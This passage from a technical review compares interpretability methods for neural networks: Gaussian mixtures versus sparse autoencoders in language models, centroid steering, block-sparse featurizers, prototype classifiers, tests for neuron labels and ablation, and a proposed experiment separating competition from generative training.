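However, the researchers fitted small new mixtures to the benchmark's own training prompts for each layer, rather than using the large mixtures with the film and "National" regions, and reported the best settings. The small mixtures had 25 or 50 components for the geography tasks and 100 or 250 for multiple choice. The SAEs were trained on general text, so part of the mixture's lead may reflect its specialized training data. The lead also depended on the layer. At layer 8 of Gemma, the mixture scored 56.0 on the continent task, below both the SAE (66.7) and DBM (69.0).

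The researchers also tested whether competition was necessary by replacing the mixture with a single factor analyzer, which has no competing components. It scored just as well on the geography tasks. All five of the mixture's wins over DBM were on those tasks, so they can't be evidence for competing components. In Gemma, using the centroids without the loadings also worked about equally well on geography.

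The multiple-choice results depended more on the mixture. With a single factor analyzer, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 35.0% in Gemma and from 70.5% to 34.8% in Llama. With centroids alone, Gemma's accuracy fell to 39%. The researchers conclude that complex tasks need local structure. But the single analyzer had only 25 or 50 directions in total, whereas each of the mixture's components had that many. Principal component analysis, which also uses one set of directions for the whole space, scored 77.9% in Gemma and 74.3% in Llama, so the single analyzer may have failed mainly because it had too few directions.

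### Steering towards a centroid

In the steering experiments, Shafran and colleagues did use the large mixtures. They replaced an activation x with

(1 − α)x + αμₖ

where α sets how far it moves towards the centroid. The model then continued the phrase "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the centroid's description, and again for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either rating is low. The researchers tried 15 strengths for each of 250 centroids per mixture and kept the best. For SAEs, they added the feature's direction to the activation, which worked better than moving towards it.

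The mixture's median score was roughly double the SAEs' in Gemma and about a third higher than theirs in Llama, where layer 8 was an exception. Larger mixtures were not consistently better. Prompting the model to discuss the concept beat both methods, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method. The mixture outscored the SAEs because its text matched the concept more closely, but that text was usually less fluent. In Gemma, its average fluency was between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the SAEs.

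The scores were also low in absolute terms. In a preliminary test on 100 units at layer 18 of Gemma, the mean score was 0.24 for centroids and 0.195 for SAE features, out of a possible 2. The standard deviations were about 0.2, so a typical unit of either kind steered weakly.

Successful steering shows that the location of an activation affects what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses each region as a unit. A centroid is close to an average of real activations from similar texts, so moving towards the film centroid should make the model write about films even if the boundary between that region and the next has no effect on later layers. Steering with a plain k-means centroid should work for the same reason, but the researchers did not try it.

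When the researchers added the centroid to the activation instead of moving the activation towards it, the mean score fell to 0.124. They see this as support for treating centroids as locations. But adding a centroid also adds the average that all activations share, which could disrupt the model whatever the centroid represents.

### Concepts that form lines and curves

Bhalla and colleagues provide evidence about the shapes that regions have to cover. Many of them work at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools. Atticus Geiger of Goodfire also co-wrote the mixture study, so this work is not an independent check on it.

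They gave Llama sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with various temperatures. At layer 19, the activations for temperatures lay along a line, those for days of the week formed a circle, and those for years formed a helix. They then moved an activation in small steps from the average for one range of values to the average for the next. As they moved it along the temperature line, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses the activation's position along the whole line.

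SAEs split such shapes among many features. Two directions are enough to capture a circle, but the SAEs needed far more features than the shapes had dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. In an example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the features belong to the same temperature scale.

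A mixture also divides a long curve into regions. These are more useful than single directions because each has a centre and can follow the curve locally. But the model does not record which regions belong to the same curve, so Shafran and colleagues had to search for related neighbours afterwards.

### Several concepts in one activation

The assumption that each input has one cause is a more serious limit. An activation may represent a day, a place and a tone of voice at once, and many interpretability researchers assume that a network adds their contributions. Suppose one concept contributes (3, 0) and another contributes (0, 3), so an activation with both is (3, 3). If a mixture has one component for each concept and gives each half the responsibility, it reconstructs (1.5, 1.5), because responsibilities sum to one and the mixture therefore averages the contributions instead of adding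 them.

Bhalla and colleagues proved a related result for methods that reconstruct activations as weighted averages of stored points. Suppose two concepts use perpendicular subspaces, and the second always contributes a vector at least 3 units long. If the stored points fit the combined data exactly, each must be at least 3 units from the first concept's own curve. The points represent combinations of the concepts, so no selection of them isolates one concept.

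Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, proposed block-sparse featurizers, which keep the multidimensional units but let several be active together:

x ≈ Σ_g z_g D_g

Each D_g is a block of a few directions, and z_g gives a position within that block. One version keeps the k longest z_g vectors and sets the others to zero. The length of z_g shows how strongly a concept is present, and its position shows which variety of the concept is present. With one direction per block, the method is much like an ordinary SAE.

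The design follows from a multiple-cause generative model. Each block is present independently with some probability, its position is equally likely to be anywhere within a ball, and the sum of the active blocks has Gaussian noise. The most probable explanation of an activation then minimizes

½‖x − Σ_g z_g D_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

where λ depends on the noise, the probability that a block is present and the volume of the ball. The blocks compete for a limited number of places, but one block's contribution doesn't have to shrink because another's grows.

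Fel and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data made from 128 known shapes, including line segments, circles and spheres. Each data point was the sum of points from four of the shapes. The table shows how much of the variance in a shape's contribution each method recovered. Each method could use only the single block or component that best matched the shape, except that an SAE could use several directions.

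| Method | Share of variance recovered |
|---|---|
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 |
| SAE | 0.53 |
| The mixture's subspaces, added together | 0.88 |
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 |
| Best possible, with the true subspaces known | 0.99 |

There are about 10.7 million ways to choose four shapes from 128, so a mixture can't have a component for each combination. For the third row, the researchers kept the subspaces that the mixture had learned, but chose the few that best fitted each data point and added their contributions. This version did better, so the mixture had found useful subspaces, and most of the loss came from its rule for combining them. However, the repaired version is no longer a mixture model, because it uses more than one component per input.

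The artificial data also favored the new method, because the researchers made the data by adding shapes together, which is the structure block-sparse featurizers assume. The experiment shows what happens to a mixture if activations are sums of this kind, but it doesn't establish that Llama's activations have this structure.

Fel and colleagues studied trained image models. In DINOv3, which learns from images without labels, blocks of up to 16 directions used only about three of them on average. Describing activations with blocks took fewer bits than with an SAE, partly because it takes fewer bits to specify which blocks are active. Choosing 8 of 4,096 blocks takes about 81 bits, whereas choosing 32 of 16,384 separate directions takes about 330. A mixture needed many bits when it used all its responsibilities. Keeping only the component with the highest responsibility greatly reduced the number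 of bits and barely affected the reconstruction, so soft competition added little there.

Two of the blocks show that a unit we can name may be only part of something larger. In InceptionV1, an older image network, earlier researchers had found neurons that each detect curves within a narrow range of angles. One block covered every angle, with position in the block representing the angle. In DINOv3, another block tracked the amount of sunlight on 12 rendered objects as the researchers moved the sun. They argue that an SAE would split this into many features for particular places and brightnesses.

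The interventions were less thorough. In the image generator SDXL, moving through a block for pretzels produced pretzels of different shapes, but the evidence is a set of pictures. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would not suit language models if applied directly. Their experiments on trained networks used only image models, and Shafran and colleagues used only language models, so neither study shows whether regions or blocks give better control over the same network.

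## How interpretability is measured and what the measures can show

Researchers have judged competing units by visualizing their weights, training probes on their outputs, labelling the units, deleting them and using them to steer a network. A unit can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The table lists the measures from the weakest evidence of what a unit does to the strongest.

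| Measure | What it tests | Meaning of "interpretable" it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the weights | Whether a person recognises a pattern in them | Readable weights |
| Probe accuracy | Whether a simple classifier can extract a concept from the layer | None of the three |
| Label | Whether a description predicts when the unit is active | Monosemantic units |
| Removal | Whether the network's behaviour depends on the unit | Causal role, in part |
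| Steering | Whether changing the unit changes behaviour as its label predicts | Causal role |

### Pictures of weights

A picture of a unit's weights does not show how much each input varies. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on each of two pixels, so it looks like a detector for the pair. If the first pixel varies by only 0.01 from image to image and the second varies between 0 and 1, the unit's activity depends almost entirely on the second. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its input before drawing the picture corrects this.

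For deeper layers, researchers have to search for pictures or generate them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) that such methods can produce convincing pictures with little connection to the computation they are supposed to explain.

### When close to a prototype doesn't mean similar

A picture of a prototype explains a decision only if people also see a similarity between the prototype and the inputs that the network places close to it. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021). They trained ProtoPNet, the classifier that compares parts of an image with learned prototypes, on photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet measures distances between feature vectors from a deep network, not between pixels.

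In one experiment, researchers changed some pixels by at most 8 of 255 levels, too little for people to see. A prototype of a bird's head had matched the head in one photograph, but after the change it matched the stomach even more strongly. The network still classified all the altered images correctly, even though the explanation had become absurd.

In their other experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the images of half the species before training. The network then matched compressed test images strongly to its prototypes, but it matched the uncompressed originals much more weakly and classified them less accurately, even though they look almost the same. The network had evidently learned to use traces of the compression, and people can't tell that from a prototype shown as a picture of a wing or a beak.

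Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. But the problem also appears in ordinary photographs. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, asked crowd workers about six prototype classifiers. The workers accepted 95% of the best method's prototypes as clear parts of the subject. When they compared prototypes with the image regions that had activated them, they judged only 32% to 43% of the pairs similar, depending on the method.

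Davoodi and colleagues also showed people the ten most active prototypes for an image and asked them to guess the network's answer. They guessed correctly 96% of the time for ProtoPNet and 49% for a method called ProtoPool. The class number and confidence level shown with each prototype weaken this evidence, because people could tally the numbers without looking at the pictures. A later survey, *This looks like what?* (2025), still describes the gap between the two kinds of similarity as unresolved.

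A mixture layer that works directly on pixels avoids half of this problem. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by up to 8 of 255 levels moves the image by at most 0.88, so its distance to any mean can't change by more than that. There is no such small limit on how far the same change can move features from a deep network. But pixel distances don't capture some similarities that people see. If a thin stroke moves sideways by its own width, the digit looks the same, but the stroke's ink falls on entirely different pixels.

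### What a probe can extract

High linear-probe accuracy is no evidence that a layer's units are monosemantic, because the probe can combine outputs from the whole layer. Suppose one unit's output a signals a cat and another's output b signals a dog. If they are replaced with two units that output a + b and a − b, neither new unit has a single meaning, but a probe can still recover a as half the sum of the new outputs and b as half their difference. A linear probe can undo any linear mixing that loses no information.

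A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties their task didn't require, and others in which a probe's accuracy didn't correlate with how much a property mattered to the model's behaviour.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A label for a unit is a prediction about which inputs activate it. It can be too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats, or too broad, such as "animal" for the same unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that many common scores can't detect one of these errors. In the paper's example, a unit responds only to pets, and the test images are two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

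| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Oikarinen and colleagues call the middle two scores recall and precision. Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet" and "dog". The overlap, usually called intersection over union, is the number of images that both activate the unit and fit the label, divided by the number that do either. Of the three labels, only "pet" gets a perfect overlap.

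They turned this into two sanity checks. They started with a correct label and either removed a random half of its positive examples, making it too narrow, or added random examples until the number of positives doubled, making it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. They tested 18 scores on units from vision and language models, and the table gives the percentage of units for which each score fell noticeably.

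| Score | After deleting examples | After adding examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Accuracy over all inputs | 23.8 | 70.4 |
| Balanced accuracy (active and inactive inputs count equally) | 98.7 | 53.7 |
| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | 95.0 | 59.2 |
| Difference in average activity with and without the concept | 59.8 | 99.3 |
| Rank correlation | 64.1 | 49.2 |
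| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| Correlation on a representative sample | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Overlap | 93.6 | 99.8 |

Only five scores passed: the last two in the table, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Rank correlation on top and random inputs failed, as did versions of balanced accuracy and AUC that swap the roles of label and activity, in addition to the failures in the table. Two other scores gave mixed results. Passing is a minimum requirement, since the checks cover only these two errors.

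Most of the failures happen because units are rarely active. Suppose a unit responds to one input in 1,000, and a label covers those inputs and equally many others. The label's overlap with the unit's active inputs is 50%, but the label scores 99.95% in a test with as many active inputs as inactive ones, because it is wrong for only about one inactive input in 1,000.

The way inputs were chosen weakens several results on competing units. Elhage and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both judged units by their strongest activations, which measures something close to recall. Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, which can hide labels that are too broad. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* checks whether a concept activates its neuron, which can fail to detect labels that are too narrow. A representative sample avoids both problems, but it must be large if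 the unit is rarely active. For a unit that responds to one input in 1,000, finding 100 active examples takes about 100,000 inputs.

### Selective units that hardly matter

Researchers usually test whether a network needs a unit by setting the unit's output to zero. Two well-known sets of these experiments seem to contradict each other.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that favor one class matter more than others. They measured each unit's selectivity as

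(m − m′) / (m + m′)

where m is the unit's average activity for its favorite class and m′ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for its favorite class and 2 for the rest scores 0.5. They then removed units one at a time and measured the increase in the loss over all classes. Selectivity barely predicted the damage on MNIST, with a rank correlation of 0.095. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units did less harm, though nearly all of this came from the early layers.

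In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. For each kind, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt recognition. The four that mattered most for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
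|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Both findings can hold, partly because one concerns accuracy on individual classes and the other concerns overall accuracy. With 365 equally common classes, losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points, so a unit can be essential for recognizing ski resorts but barely affect overall accuracy. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) draws the same contrast between Morcos and colleagues' result and an earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who also found that a few units dominate the accuracy of particular classes.

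This can't be the whole explanation, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes, and losing one of them would be obvious. Responding to one class is also different from responding to one concept. Snow appears in many kinds of scene, so a snow detector can have a clear meaning but low class selectivity. Bau and colleagues found that the units closest to a nameable concept tended to be important for many classes. Morcos and colleagues said they had not measured selectivity for features such as snow.

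Removing a single unit can also understate its importance, because another unit may carry the same information. Bau and colleagues removed up to 20 units together. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this criticism of single-unit removal, and adds that removal can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. Researchers tested that need by training networks with a penalty on class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks didn't need selectivity, and that it impaired them in some cases. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee selective units, and a designer who wants them has to reward them separately.

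In the ski resort experiment, Bau and colleagues chose the units for their importance and looked at their labels afterwards. They ran a stricter test on a network that generates pictures of churches, choosing units by their labels and then measuring the effect of changing them. When they removed the 20 units that best matched trees, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or sky. The labels matched the units' effects, but nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units also draw trees.

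The effect of removing a unit depends on what replaces its output. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activity did more damage than setting them to zero. Later layers can also compensate for a missing part, so a small effect doesn't prove that the part was unused.

Researchers can separate the effect of losing a unit in a competitive layer from the effect of redistributing its responsibility by comparing removal before the softmax with removal after it. In the worked example, deleting the first unit before the softmax raises the second unit's responsibility from 0.18 to 1, while setting the first unit's output to zero after the softmax leaves the second unit's responsibility at 0.18. Any difference in the network's behaviour between the two cases comes from the redistribution.

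### Steering and the limits of a label

Steering is the strongest of these measures because it tests a specific prediction based on the label. Removing a unit is a weaker test because almost any damage counts as an effect. Researchers commonly label a sparse autoencoder feature from the texts that activate it most, then steer with it at one typical strength.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered features at a range of strengths. One feature of Google's Gemma-2-2B-it had a label about the model's disclaimers that it is only an AI. When the researchers subtracted the feature's direction at a moderate strength, the share of answers to three introspective questions that contained such a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%. The share using a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%, and the text remained as varied as before. The drop in disclaimers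 could be predicted from the label, but the switch to "we" could not. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that a label drawn from top contexts may describe what the direction does at the activity levels typical of the data, and not its causal effect in general.

There is little evidence for this. A similar feature in a Qwen model replaced disclaimers with philosophical musing, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. A screen of the 50 top-ranked features in that model found no other coherent switch. An SAE feature's activity can't fall below zero, so subtracting more of it than was present may push the model into states it never reaches on its own. The new voice could then result from those states rather than from the feature's normal role.

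Their controls are useful for any steering experiment. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features left recipes and instructions intact, but suppressing all three put meaningless placeholder codes in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions that distorted the activations about as much produced such codes in only 6 of 2,400 answers, so the damage depended on the direction and not just on the size of the distortion. In another condition, the usual checks for broken text found no failures, even though the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal. Steering towards a mixture's centroid needs the same kind of control, such as moving the activation equally far towards the centroid of an unrelated region.

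### Several explanations that pass the same test

Different explanations of the same network can pass strict tests of cause and effect equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by computing "A or B" and "A and B", then checking that the first is true and the second false. It could also compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true.

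The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively for circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves. They found 85 that did so perfectly. The units in each circuit could be read as logic gates in an average of about 536 consistent ways, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps should. This search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

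As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the readings to one either.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks, and that several explanations may be acceptable if each can be used to predict and control behaviour. That is enough for steering a model, but not for finding out which algorithm it uses. A generative layer rules out some explanations because its design fixes how each unit computes its match with the input, though not how later layers use the result. A label for a competing unit should therefore not only pass intervention tests but also do better on them than specific rival labels.

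### A test that would isolate the generative part

The closest existing experiment, *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026), compared electrocardiogram prototypes learned from unlabelled recordings with prototypes learned from diagnoses. Seven final-year medical students, who didn't know which were which, accepted 91.4% of the prototypes learned without labels as good examples of the diagnosis, and 66.4% of those learned from diagnoses. The network trained on diagnoses predicted them slightly better, though. The two networks also learned from different datasets. The researchers had trained a version with diagnoses on the larger dataset, but they didn't show it to the students. The unlabelled training wasn't generative, since it taught the network to recognise recordings from the same patient.

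A direct test would train four versions of one network, with the same size and data, and switch competition and the generative objective on and off separately. In every version, unit k of the layer under test has a mean μₖ and computes

sₖ = −‖x − μₖ‖² / 2σ²

Without competition, its output is aₖ = exp(sₖ). With competition, the layer divides this by the total over all units, which gives the responsibilities. All four versions learn to classify by backpropagation. In the two generative versions, each mean also moves towards the inputs that match it:

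μₖ ← μₖ + η aₖ (x − μₖ)

| | Classification only | Classification and generative update |
|---|---|---|
| **No competition** | Units respond independently and learn only to classify | Each unit also moves towards a dense group of inputs, whatever the others do |
| **Competition** | Units share the credit but learn only to classify | Units share the credit and also learn as a mixture |

With competition, the added update is Nowlan's rule for a mixture of equally wide, equally common Gaussians. Without competition, the update is the same except that each unit's Gaussian value is not divided by the sum of all the units' values. Suppose the input is 1 and two units have means of 0 and 3, with σ = 1. The first unit's output is 0.82 with competition and 0.61 without. Adding a third unit with a mean of 1 lowers the first unit's output to 0.35 with competition but leaves it at 0.61 without, because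 a unit's output depends on the other units only when they compete.

Nothing prevents the independent units from learning the same concept, so researchers should count distinct concepts as well as accurately labelled units. They should also choose σ separately for each version so that a typical input activates the same number of units in all of them. Otherwise, a difference in sparsity could be mistaken for an effect of competition or of the generative update.

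Raters would then label randomly chosen units without knowing which version each unit came from, using inputs from its whole range of activity, including weak responses. Other raters would use the labels to predict activity on a new representative sample, and the score would be the correlation between predicted and actual activity. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of accurately labelled units requires about 385 units per version. Units in one network aren't independent, so the experiment would also need several training runs of each version.

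Before the interventions, raters would write down which of the network's answers should change when a unit is removed or strengthened. The researchers would remove each competing unit once before the softmax and once after it, and compare every result with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. They would also check whether the unit's own label predicted the changes better than another unit's label.

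The effect of the generative update is the difference between the two columns within each row. If the update improves labels and interventions in both rows, units benefit from modelling their input whether or not they compete. If it helps only in the lower row, the benefit depends on combining the update with competition. Running the test on data with one cause per input, and again on data with several, would show whether either result depends on the mixture's central assumption that each input has a single cause.
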